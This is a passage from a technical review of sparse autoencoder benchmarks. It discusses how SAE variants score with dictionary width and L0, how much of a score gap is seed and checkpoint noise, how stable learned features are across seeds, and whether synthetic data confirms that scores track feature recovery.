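If the estimate is roughly right, the L0 targets in the usual SAEBench comparison (20, 40, 80 and 160) are all too low for this layer, and Matryoshka's lead fades at about the L0 where ordinary SAEs should start to work properly. Matryoshka may then be the variant that performs best with too few active latents. That would still be useful to someone who wants a sparse SAE, but the comparison doesn't show that Matryoshka would find better features than a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 250.

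In the same experiments, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU did far better on sparse probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. A single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, and BatchTopK's single threshold can't adjust for that.

These JumpReLU SAEs use a more recent training recipe from Anthropic. In the 50-feature test, a wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to 11. That helps someone find the right L0, but it makes comparisons at matched L0 harder. A researcher who wanted a JumpReLU SAE at an L0 of 5 would have to raise the penalty a long way before L0 moved much.

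### What changes in a wider dictionary

As dictionary size grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every variant Karvonen and colleagues trained. Absorption got worse for all variants, though only slightly for Matryoshka. At a fixed ablation budget, SCR scores fell for most variants but generally rose for Matryoshka.

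The SAEBench team also evaluated Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, which have up to about a million latents each. These SAEs cover three layers of Gemma-2-2B and three of Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability again improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The trends continue in dictionaries about 16 times as large as the widest ones the team trained, though this was tested only for JumpReLU SAEs.

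The layer affects unlearning scores more than the width does. In the last of the three layers, Gemma Scope SAEs scored close to zero on unlearning whatever their width, but sparse probing scores improved in later layers.

The two SAEs in Chanin's audit also come from Gemma Scope, and both are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are averages over five runs of each evaluation:

| Score | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
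|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.871 | 0.852 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

The smaller SAE is much better on SCR, but neither SAE is better on sae-probes at k = 1. The original probing score drops by 0.034 at k = 1 while the sae-probes score doesn't change, so the drop may have more to do with the original 35 tasks than with concepts in general.

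The two SAEs may differ in L0 as well as width. Chanin reports an L0 of 124.7 for the smaller one, but his score tables don't list L0 for either. SCR also depends on L0, so some of the 0.113 gap could come from a difference in L0 rather than width.

### Why SCR falls as dictionaries grow

Karvonen and colleagues favour an explanation based on feature splitting, where a wide SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. If a small SAE represents gender with 8 latents and a larger one uses 32, an SCR test that ablates 10 latents can remove all of the gender information from the first but less than a third from the second. Matryoshka's short prefixes preserve general latents, which would explain why its SCR improves instead.

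Another possible explanation for the lower SCR scores of larger dictionaries is that SCR ablates the same number of latents whatever the dictionary's size, which is a smaller share of a larger one. To test this, the team repeated the comparison between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, varying the number ablated from 5 to 500. Most variants still got worse with width, so the result doesn't depend on one particular number. But each comparison ablated the same number in both SAEs, so the test doesn't show what would happen if that number grew with the dictionary.

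Chanin's full results make a rough version of that comparison possible:

| N | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 16,000 latents | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| SCR, 65,000 latents | 0.048 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| TPP, 16,000 latents | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| TPP, 65,000 latents | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.157 | 0.345 |

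The larger SAE has four times as many latents as the smaller one. When its budget N is also four times as large, it scores higher on both SCR (0.263 at N = 20, compared with 0.215 at N = 5) and TPP (0.045 compared with 0.022). At equal budgets, the smaller SAE scores higher on SCR up to N = 50, and the larger one scores higher at N = 100 and 500. The smaller SAE's best SCR score at any budget is 0.410, compared with 0.364 for the larger one. Both are averages over five runs, and evaluation noise would not normally produce a gap this large between such averages.

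The ablation budget matters, but I don't think it is an alternative explanation to splitting. If a wide SAE still kept gender in 8 latents, a budget of 10 would be enough no matter how many other latents the dictionary contained. The fixed budget hurts the wider SAE only because the concept is spread over more latents. Which comparison is fairer depends on the purpose. A person who plans to inspect 20 latents by hand gets less from the larger SAE, but someone who ablates latents automatically can use more of them.

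The RAVEL results fit this account. RAVEL learns which latents to use and has no fixed budget, and the larger SAE scores slightly higher on it. Absorption also gets worse with width, but its score doesn't depend on an ablation budget, so wider dictionaries must have some other problem too.

Splitting doesn't explain the ReLU results, though. Karvonen and colleagues write in a heading that Matryoshka is the only variant whose disentanglement improves with scale, but they report in the caption of their chart on ablation budgets that SCR improves with width for ReLU too. ReLU SAEs have no prefixes to protect general latents, and their absorption gets worse as they grow. They start with the lowest SCR scores of any variant, so perhaps their scores had little room to fall, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

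Training may also affect the results, since latents in the largest SAEs may have been further from converging. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the amount of computation grew with the dictionary but the data didn't. At an L0 of 80, those tokens produce 40 billion activations in total. The average latent therefore fires about 9.8 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but about 610,000 times in one of 65,536.

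Two results count against this. The SCR scores of Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same data generally improved with width. Chanin found that SCR at N = 10 fell during training for both of his BatchTopK SAEs, so more data would not obviously help. Training wide SAEs for longer would be a better test, especially for absorption, where even Matryoshka SAEs get slightly worse with width.

### What goes wrong in a narrow dictionary

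Splitting and absorption are problems of wide dictionaries. A dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features has a different problem, feature hedging, in which a latent picks up parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. The two-feature example from *Sparse but Wrong*, in which the SAE could use only one latent at a time, also applies to hedging. If the SAE had only one latent in total, the losses would be the same, and training would again favor the mixture.

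*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) includes a test with two weakly correlated features. The second appeared on 20% of the inputs that contained the first and on 10% of the others. An SAE with too few latents to represent both features mixed them when the L1 penalty was 0.001 but learned the first one correctly when the penalty was 0.1. A mixed latent fires slightly more often, and the stronger penalty on those extra activations outweighed the benefit of mixing. An SAE with enough latents learned both features.

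In this test a strong push towards sparsity prevented mixing, while in the BatchTopK experiments a low L0 caused it. The two methods limit L0 differently. An L1 penalty adds to the loss for every activation, whereas BatchTopK caps the number of activations and doesn't penalise those within the cap. Two variants can therefore be under different pressure to mix features even when their L0s match.

Width also affects which L0 is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated their 50-feature test with SAEs of only 25 latents, which should learn the 25 most common features. On average, 7.6 of those features are active at once, compared with 11 of the full 50. The latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, although even there they contained traces of the rarer features. The best L0 is therefore likely to be higher for a wide SAE than for a narrow one. If so, when SAEs with 4,000 and 65,000 latents are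 compared at an L0 of 80, the larger one is further below its best L0. This could be another reason wide SAEs do worse on some scores, and SAEBench's scaling results can't rule it out.

### What hedging implies for Matryoshka

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries. In the version by Bussmann and colleagues, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without the other 63,488. The nested loss protects those latents from absorption, but it should also make them more prone to hedging.

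The "starts with S" example shows how. Suppose that S words other than "short" make up 40% of tokens and "short" makes up another 40%, which is far too many but keeps the arithmetic simple. The S latent is in the first prefix and the "short" latent comes later. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The mixed latent in the table points two parts towards S and one part towards "short". When the "short" latent is available, it fires at whatever strength gives the best reconstruction:

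| | Error of first prefix | Error of full dictionary | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure S latent | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Mixed latent | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.256 |

An ordinary SAE with the same two latents has a loss that includes only the middle column, so its S latent stays pure as long as both latents can fire. The Matryoshka loss is the sum of the two columns, which is lower for the mixture. If "short" were rarer, the best mixture would contain less of it, but still some in this simplified set-up without biases. This is because tilting the S latent toward "short" by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the first prefix's error roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the full dictionary's error grows only with $\varepsilon^2$.

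The errors of the larger prefixes thus limit hedging. This may explain why, when Bussmann and colleagues stopped those errors from influencing the earlier latents, absorption improved at low L0 but several other scores fell. Without that influence, the first prefix trains like an ordinary narrow SAE, which should lead to more hedging. Their version with ten prefixes also fits this explanation, since it had less absorption but its latents scored lower on automated interpretability. But neither experiment measured hedging directly. In their test with 20 artificial features arranged in a tree, the Matryoshka SAE recovered general and specific features separately, so hedging isn't always large enough to see.

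The inner levels might also help explain why Matryoshka does best at low L0. Most of its active latents come from the front of the dictionary, which works like a much narrower SAE and so probably has a lower best L0. An L0 of 40 or 80 could be too low for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,000 latents but about right for the first few thousand latents of a Matryoshka SAE. Researchers could test this on artificial data by varying L0 and comparing the front latents separately with the true features.

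## How much of a score difference is seed noise

Two SAEs with the same variant, width and L0 can score differently because both training and evaluation involve randomness. Most comparisons so far train one SAE per setting and evaluate it once, so they can't show how much of a score difference is due to chance. The main attempt to measure this is the May 2026 audit of SAEBench by Chanin, one of fifteen coauthors on the SAEBench paper by Karvonen and colleagues. Earlier that year, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso introduced SynthSAEBench, they considered benchmarks based on language models too noisy to tell improved variants apart.

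The audit leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which Chanin regards as a test for one specific fault. It therefore gives no noise estimate for absorption, one of the scores where Matryoshka's lead is clearest.

### Where the noise comes in

- Reseed noise is the spread in a score when someone evaluates the same SAE again with another random seed. The SAE stays the same, but the evaluation may, for example, pick different latents for the judge model to grade.
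- Training-seed noise is the spread between SAEs trained identically except for the seed, which sets the starting weights and sometimes also the order of the data.
- Checkpoint noise is the movement of a score between successive saved copies, or checkpoints, of a single training run.

If these are independent, their variances add up. When a researcher trains each of two variants once and evaluates one checkpoint of each, the gap between the scores has the variance

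$$\text{Var}(\Delta) = 2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{reseed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}\right)$$

The factor of 2 accounts for noise from both SAEs. Checkpoint noise is hard to measure separately because every checkpoint needs its own evaluation, which adds reseed noise.

Repeating the evaluation reduces only the noise from reseeding the evaluation. Suppose that this noise has a standard deviation of 0.008 and that training seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 0.020, and ignore variation between checkpoints. One evaluation of one SAE then has a total standard deviation of 0.0215. Averaging five evaluations of the same SAE lowers it only to 0.0203 and takes five times as much evaluation compute. A researcher should train more SAEs with different seeds instead.

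### Evaluating the same SAE again

Chanin evaluated four public SAEs five times each, with a different seed every time. He turned off the storage of activations between runs so that no run could reuse another's. These are some of the results for the JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
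| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |

The percentages make the contrast between scores look larger than it is. TPP's 39% and sparse probing's 1.2% correspond to almost the same standard deviation, and TPP's percentage is higher because its average is close to zero. The noise matters more for TPP because different SAEs also get very similar scores at N = 10. For the JumpReLU SAE with 16,000 latents, Chanin's five runs averaged 0.037, while the SAEBench team had published a score of 0.025, which is also Chanin's average for the SAE with 65,000 latents. Whether the smaller SAE looks better at TPP therefore depends on which evaluation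 a reader uses.

RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each vary by nearly 0.02 between seeds, but their mean, the disentanglement score, varies by only 0.001. So when one score rises, the other must fall by almost the same amount. This is probably because the learned mask differs between seeds, and a mask that changes the intended attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more. Comparing SAEs on the cause score alone could therefore show a difference that disappears in the mean.

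Grading the same 1,000 latents every time makes the automated interpretability score easier to repeat, but not more accurate. When Chanin also tried this, the standard deviation for the 65,000-latent SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002, but the average rose from 0.839 to 0.846, perhaps because the fixed set contained slightly easier latents.

The other two SAEs were for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. Chanin suggests that standard deviations differ by up to a factor of about two between SAEs, which holds for SCR at N = 10 (0.005 to 0.009). His full tables show much larger differences elsewhere. For TPP at N = 20, the standard deviation is 0.001 on GPT-2 Small and 0.021 on the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE. For SCR at N = 500, it ranges from 0.007 to 0.060. A noise estimate from one SAE is therefore unreliable for TPP, or for SCR at large N, on another SAE.

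### How large a gap has to be

Chanin turns these standard deviations into a minimum gap for comparing two SAEs that someone has evaluated once each. If both have the same true score, the gap between their measured scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the reseed standard deviation. With a known $\sigma$, 95% of such gaps would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$. But five runs give only a rough estimate $s$, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The t-distribution allows for this. With five runs it has four degrees of freedom, and its 95% limit is 2.776 instead of 1.96:

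$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Suppose one SAE scores 0.200 on SCR at N = 10 and another scores 0.174. With $s$ at 0.008, the threshold is 0.031, so the gap of 0.026 is too small to count as reliable. It is still weak evidence for the first SAE, because under the same assumptions, noise alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

The same threshold of 0.031 can serve as a rough check on the OrtSAE results. OrtSAE's SCR gain over BatchTopK on Gemma was 0.014, well below the threshold. Matryoshka's gain over BatchTopK in the same table was 0.077, which reseed noise would hardly ever produce. But a gap above the threshold shows only that one trained SAE scores higher than another. Judging whether the variant is better also requires accounting for training-seed noise, which this formula ignores.

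For several evaluations of each SAE, Chanin gives

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $S$ is the number of evaluations per SAE. He states that this comes to roughly $1.6s$ for three and $1.0s$ for five. The formula gives larger values. For three evaluations it is 2.776 × √(2/3), or 2.27, and for five it is 2.306 × √(2/5), or 1.46. The printed figures match what the formula would give without the √2, so anyone who used them would accept gaps about 30% too small.

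| Evaluations per SAE | Multiple of $s$ | SCR, N = 10 | TPP, N = 10 | Sparse probing, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

An SCR gap of 0.026 would count as reliable if each SAE were evaluated three times. The TPP gap of 0.012 between the two Gemma SAEs at N = 10 would not count as reliable even with five evaluations of each.

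### Training the same SAE again

To measure training-seed noise, Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with random prefix widths on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He compared four settings, which drew one, two, three or four widths per training step, and trained each with three seeds. The settings differ by the kind of small change that people often make when they tune a variant. All twelve SAEs had 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 100, and trained on 300 million tokens.

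He evaluated each run every 30 million tokens and kept the nine checkpoints from 60 million onwards, which gives 108 values for each score. Let $x_{vst}$ be the value for setting $v$, seed $s$ and checkpoint $t$, $\bar{x}_{vs}$ the average over one run's checkpoints, and $\bar{x}_v$ the average over all three runs of a setting. Chanin split the variance into three parts:

$$V_{\text{setting}} = \text{Var}_v(\bar{x}_v)$$

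$$V_{\text{seed}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{v} \text{Var}_s(\bar{x}_{vs})$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{v}\sum_{s} \text{Var}_t(x_{vst})$$

The first measures how much the settings' averages differ, the second how much seeds differ within a setting, and the third how much the score moves within a run. Chanin reports each as a share of their sum. A made-up case with two settings, two seeds and two checkpoints shows the calculation:

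| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.26, 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Setting B | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.32 |

Setting A averages 0.30 and setting B averages 0.32, so the variance between settings is 0.0001. The variance between seeds is 0.0009 for A and 0.0001 for B, which averages 0.0005. The variance within each run is 0.0001. Of the total variance of 0.0007, the setting accounts for 14% and the seed for 71%. B has the higher average, but a researcher who had used only the first seed would have picked A.

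The setting's share is above zero even for pure noise, because averages of random numbers differ a little. Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of random numbers with the same layout. The share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of them, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in fewer than 0.1%. He treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a score can distinguish between the settings.

Seven of 34 scores pass that test, where SCR at N = 10 and SCR at N = 20, for example, count as two scores. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of live latents. The others are sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and RAVEL disentanglement. Here are the shares for a selection:

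| Score | Setting | Checkpoint | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
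| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

For some scores, the simulation underestimates how large the setting's share can be from noise alone. It draws every value independently, so it leaves out lasting differences between training seeds, such as one seed's SAE scoring higher at all nine checkpoints. Real seeds do produce such differences. If these differences were the only noise, each setting's average over three seeds would still contain a third of the seed variance, and the setting's share would be around 0.25 even with no real difference between settings.

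A stricter test compares the setting's variance with a third of the seed variance. A standard F-test for this layout requires a ratio of about 4.1. The ratio is about 10 for sae-probes at k = 1, about 8 at k = 5, and far larger for mean squared error. It is only about 2.9 for RAVEL disentanglement, so Chanin's seventh score is doubtful. The RAVEL disentanglement ranking of the four settings also changed a lot from seed to seed, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for sae-probes at both values of k and 1.00 for mean squared error.

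A low share doesn't necessarily mean a score is bad. The four settings may produce equally good latents, in which case even a perfect score would show no difference. They do differ in reconstruction, where drawing one width per step came first with every seed, but SAEs can differ in reconstruction without differing in how well they separate concepts. Still, the panel shows that someone who compared these settings with one run each would often have picked a winner by luck.

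On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR at N = 10, TPP at N = 10 and sparse probing at k = 1, a different setting won on each of the three seeds. Chance alone could produce this. Of the 64 possible combinations of winners for four settings and three seeds, 24 contain three different winners. Random scores would therefore produce three different winners 38% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores. For this reason, Chanin treats the nine as an illustration and not as further evidence. Another nine scores had the same winner on all three seeds, compared with about two expected by chance.

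The best way to reduce noise depends on the score. For SCR at N = 20 and sparse probing at k = 1, most of the variance comes from the training seed, so reducing it requires training several SAEs with different seeds. For TPP and sae-probes, most of it comes from movement between checkpoints, so averaging the last few checkpoints of one run should help. Some of that movement is real improvement, however, which makes the estimate of the setting's share of the variance too low for scores that rise steadily. The estimates also come from only three seeds, the fewest that allow the variance to be split this way, and Chanin warns against relying on the exact shares.

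### When the SAEs differ more

In his other panel, Chanin compared four SAEs, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka at each of two $k$ values, 50 and 100. Each trained for 1.5 billion tokens, and he evaluated them at 28 checkpoints. For each score, he calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the standard deviation of the SAEs' average scores by the standard deviation of checkpoint scores around each SAE's smooth trend.

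| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| TPP, N = 5 and 10 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

If both the true differences and the noise are normally distributed, a ratio of 1 means that comparing one checkpoint of each SAE ranks a random pair correctly about 75% of the time. This rises to about 85% at a ratio of 2 and about 95% at 6. Most scores can therefore detect differences of this size, including SCR, although it could not reliably separate the four Matryoshka settings.

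The panel doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the variant, because two of its SAEs have twice the $k$ of the other two and most SAEBench scores depend on L0. A score could therefore have a high ratio because it changes with sparsity, even if it doesn't reliably differ between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0.

It also has only one training seed per SAE, so an unusually good run looks the same as a better variant. Chanin argues that these SAEs differ enough for one seed to be broadly sufficient. That is reasonable for sae-probes, whose training-seed noise was small in the Matryoshka panel. But in the same panel, the seed variance for SCR at N = 20 was four times the checkpoint variance. If the same were true here, including seed variance in the noise would lower a ratio of 3.5–3.9 to 1.6–1.7.

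Chanin says more seeds would have taken too much compute. Each of these runs took about 12 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and evaluating all the checkpoints in both panels took an estimated 500 to 650 hours. But training two more seeds per SAE and evaluating them only at the end would have taken roughly 120 hours in total and tested the main assumption.

The OrtSAE paper provides some of the missing evidence for Matryoshka. It reports the same Matryoshka lead over BatchTopK on SCR for two language models, so luck with one training run is an unlikely explanation. Smaller score differences, such as those between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, have no comparable support.

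### Different seeds find different features

Two training runs can get nearly the same score with different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They compared pairs of SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches the latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

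By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single SAE misses interpretable features that another seed would find. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, but the closest latent in another run was unrelated.

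The earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, even though the seed changed both the starting weights and the data. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies reporting high overlap between seeds used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents. In their own tests, ReLU and Gated SAEs also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and overlap fell as dictionaries grew.

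Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. A latent reappears in another SAE if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Here are their results for several variants with 16,384 latents:

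| Variant | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU is the most stable variant and reconstructs worst, but variants that reconstruct equally well can still differ in stability. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test Matryoshka, the variant with the most SAEBench wins.

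In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, twenty times as much data as the SAEBench team used. Setting unstable latents to zero damaged reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed to allow for how rarely they fire. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable latents more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles.

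Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents come from an arbitrary choice of directions within a shared space. If several features lie in the same plane, different sets of directions can reconstruct that plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run also spanned nearly the same space as those from another. These results show that an arbitrary choice of directions can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all of those in real models.

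If SAEs trained with different seeds represent the same space with different latents, scores that depend on only a few latents should vary more between seeds. This fits the large training-seed share for sparse probing at k = 1, where each task's score depends on one latent. sae-probes also uses a single latent at k = 1, but it averages over 113 datasets, so chance differences in individual latents probably affect its score less.

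Sparsity also affects stability, which complicates comparisons between variants. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% at a $k$ of 32 to 11.8% at 80. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost no stability at a $k$ of 256, however long the training. *Sparse but Wrong* claims that an L0 of 200 to 250 is about right for Gemma-2-2B, and one would expect separate runs to agree more when they learn the correct features. The two findings seem at odds, but they don't directly contradict each other because the experiments used different models and layers. *Neighbor Crowding* also used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would reappear, with an AUC of 0.869, so a researcher may not need to train many SAEs to find the unstable latents.

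SAEBench scores are a poor guide to whether two SAEs contain the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. A BatchTopK SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and sparse probing, but shared only 29% of its latents with it by Paulo and Belrose's definition. With 5 million tokens, the overlap was 2%. Two runs on 500 million tokens with different seeds would also differ in their latents, so not all of the mismatch comes from having less data.

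*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports an even larger mismatch for SAEs trained with little compute. Their reconstruction could make training look finished even when the similarity between decoders from different seeds was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

The reverse test is to make an SAE more stable and see whether its scores improve. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting SAE briefly. Compared with a standard TopK SAE, its scores changed as follows:

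| Score | Standard | Stable latents | Change | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.656 | 0.673 | +0.017 | 0.024 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 | +0.032 | 0.012 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.269 | 0.258 | −0.011 | 0.016 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.107 | 0.090 | −0.017 | 0.004 |

The limits in the last column are the reseed standard deviations from Chanin's GPT-2 SAE multiplied by 3.93. They are approximate because that SAE comes from a neighbouring layer and has twice as many latents, and Chanin used a different judge model for automated interpretability. By this standard, the stable SAE is easier to interpret and slightly worse on TPP, while the changes in sparse probing and SCR could be noise. SCR therefore gives no good reason to prefer the stable SAE, even though other training runs can reproduce its latents.

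## Whether a higher score means better features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The average length of an SAE's encoder weights, for example, would be the same on every evaluation and might differ clearly between variants, but it doesn't measure feature quality. A valid score rises when an SAE's latents match the model's features more closely. To test whether a score does this, researchers need SAEs whose quality they already know. They have either built activations from features they chose, or deliberately disabled part of an SAE to see whether its scores drop.

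### Activations built from known features

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates artificial activations instead of taking them from a language model. Its standard version has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is the sum of the features that happen to be present:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it is absent), and $b$ is a constant offset. On average, 34 features are present at a time, and some are hundreds of times more common than others.

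The artificial data is built to imitate a real model, with 10,880 of its features arranged in 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent, for a total of 85 features. A child can appear only with its parent, and only one of a parent's children can appear at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". The features also have weak random correlations. In real SAEs, hierarchy leads to absorption and correlation leads to hedging, so the artificial data should cause the same faults. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for real models are probably also too small to hold every feature.

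They measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares decoder directions with the true ones. It pairs latents with features one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, M)} \sum_{(i,j)\, \in\, \text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, $L$ is the number of latents and $M$ the number of features. Suppose that latent 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with feature A and 0.3 with feature B, and latent 2 has 0.8 with A and 0.1 with B. The best pairing gives A to latent 2 and B to latent 1, for an MCC of 0.55. Both latents mostly represent A, but only one of them gets credit for it.

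The other measure, F1, measures whether each latent fires when its best-matching feature is present and doesn't fire otherwise. A latent that points in exactly the right direction but fires too often has a good MCC but a poor F1.

### Which scores track recovery

Chanin used this data to test three SAEBench scores. He trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five variants (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) and seven L0s from 15 to 45. He then built artificial versions of the benchmark tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both present. TPP used groups of four sibling features, and SCR used pairs of features from different trees. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so he couldn't test them this way.

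The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the two measures of recovery. A value of +1 means a score ranks the SAEs in the same order as the measure, and −1 means the reverse order. All the tasks use the 4,096 most common features, the ones SAEs of this size should learn.

| Score | Setting | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
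| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

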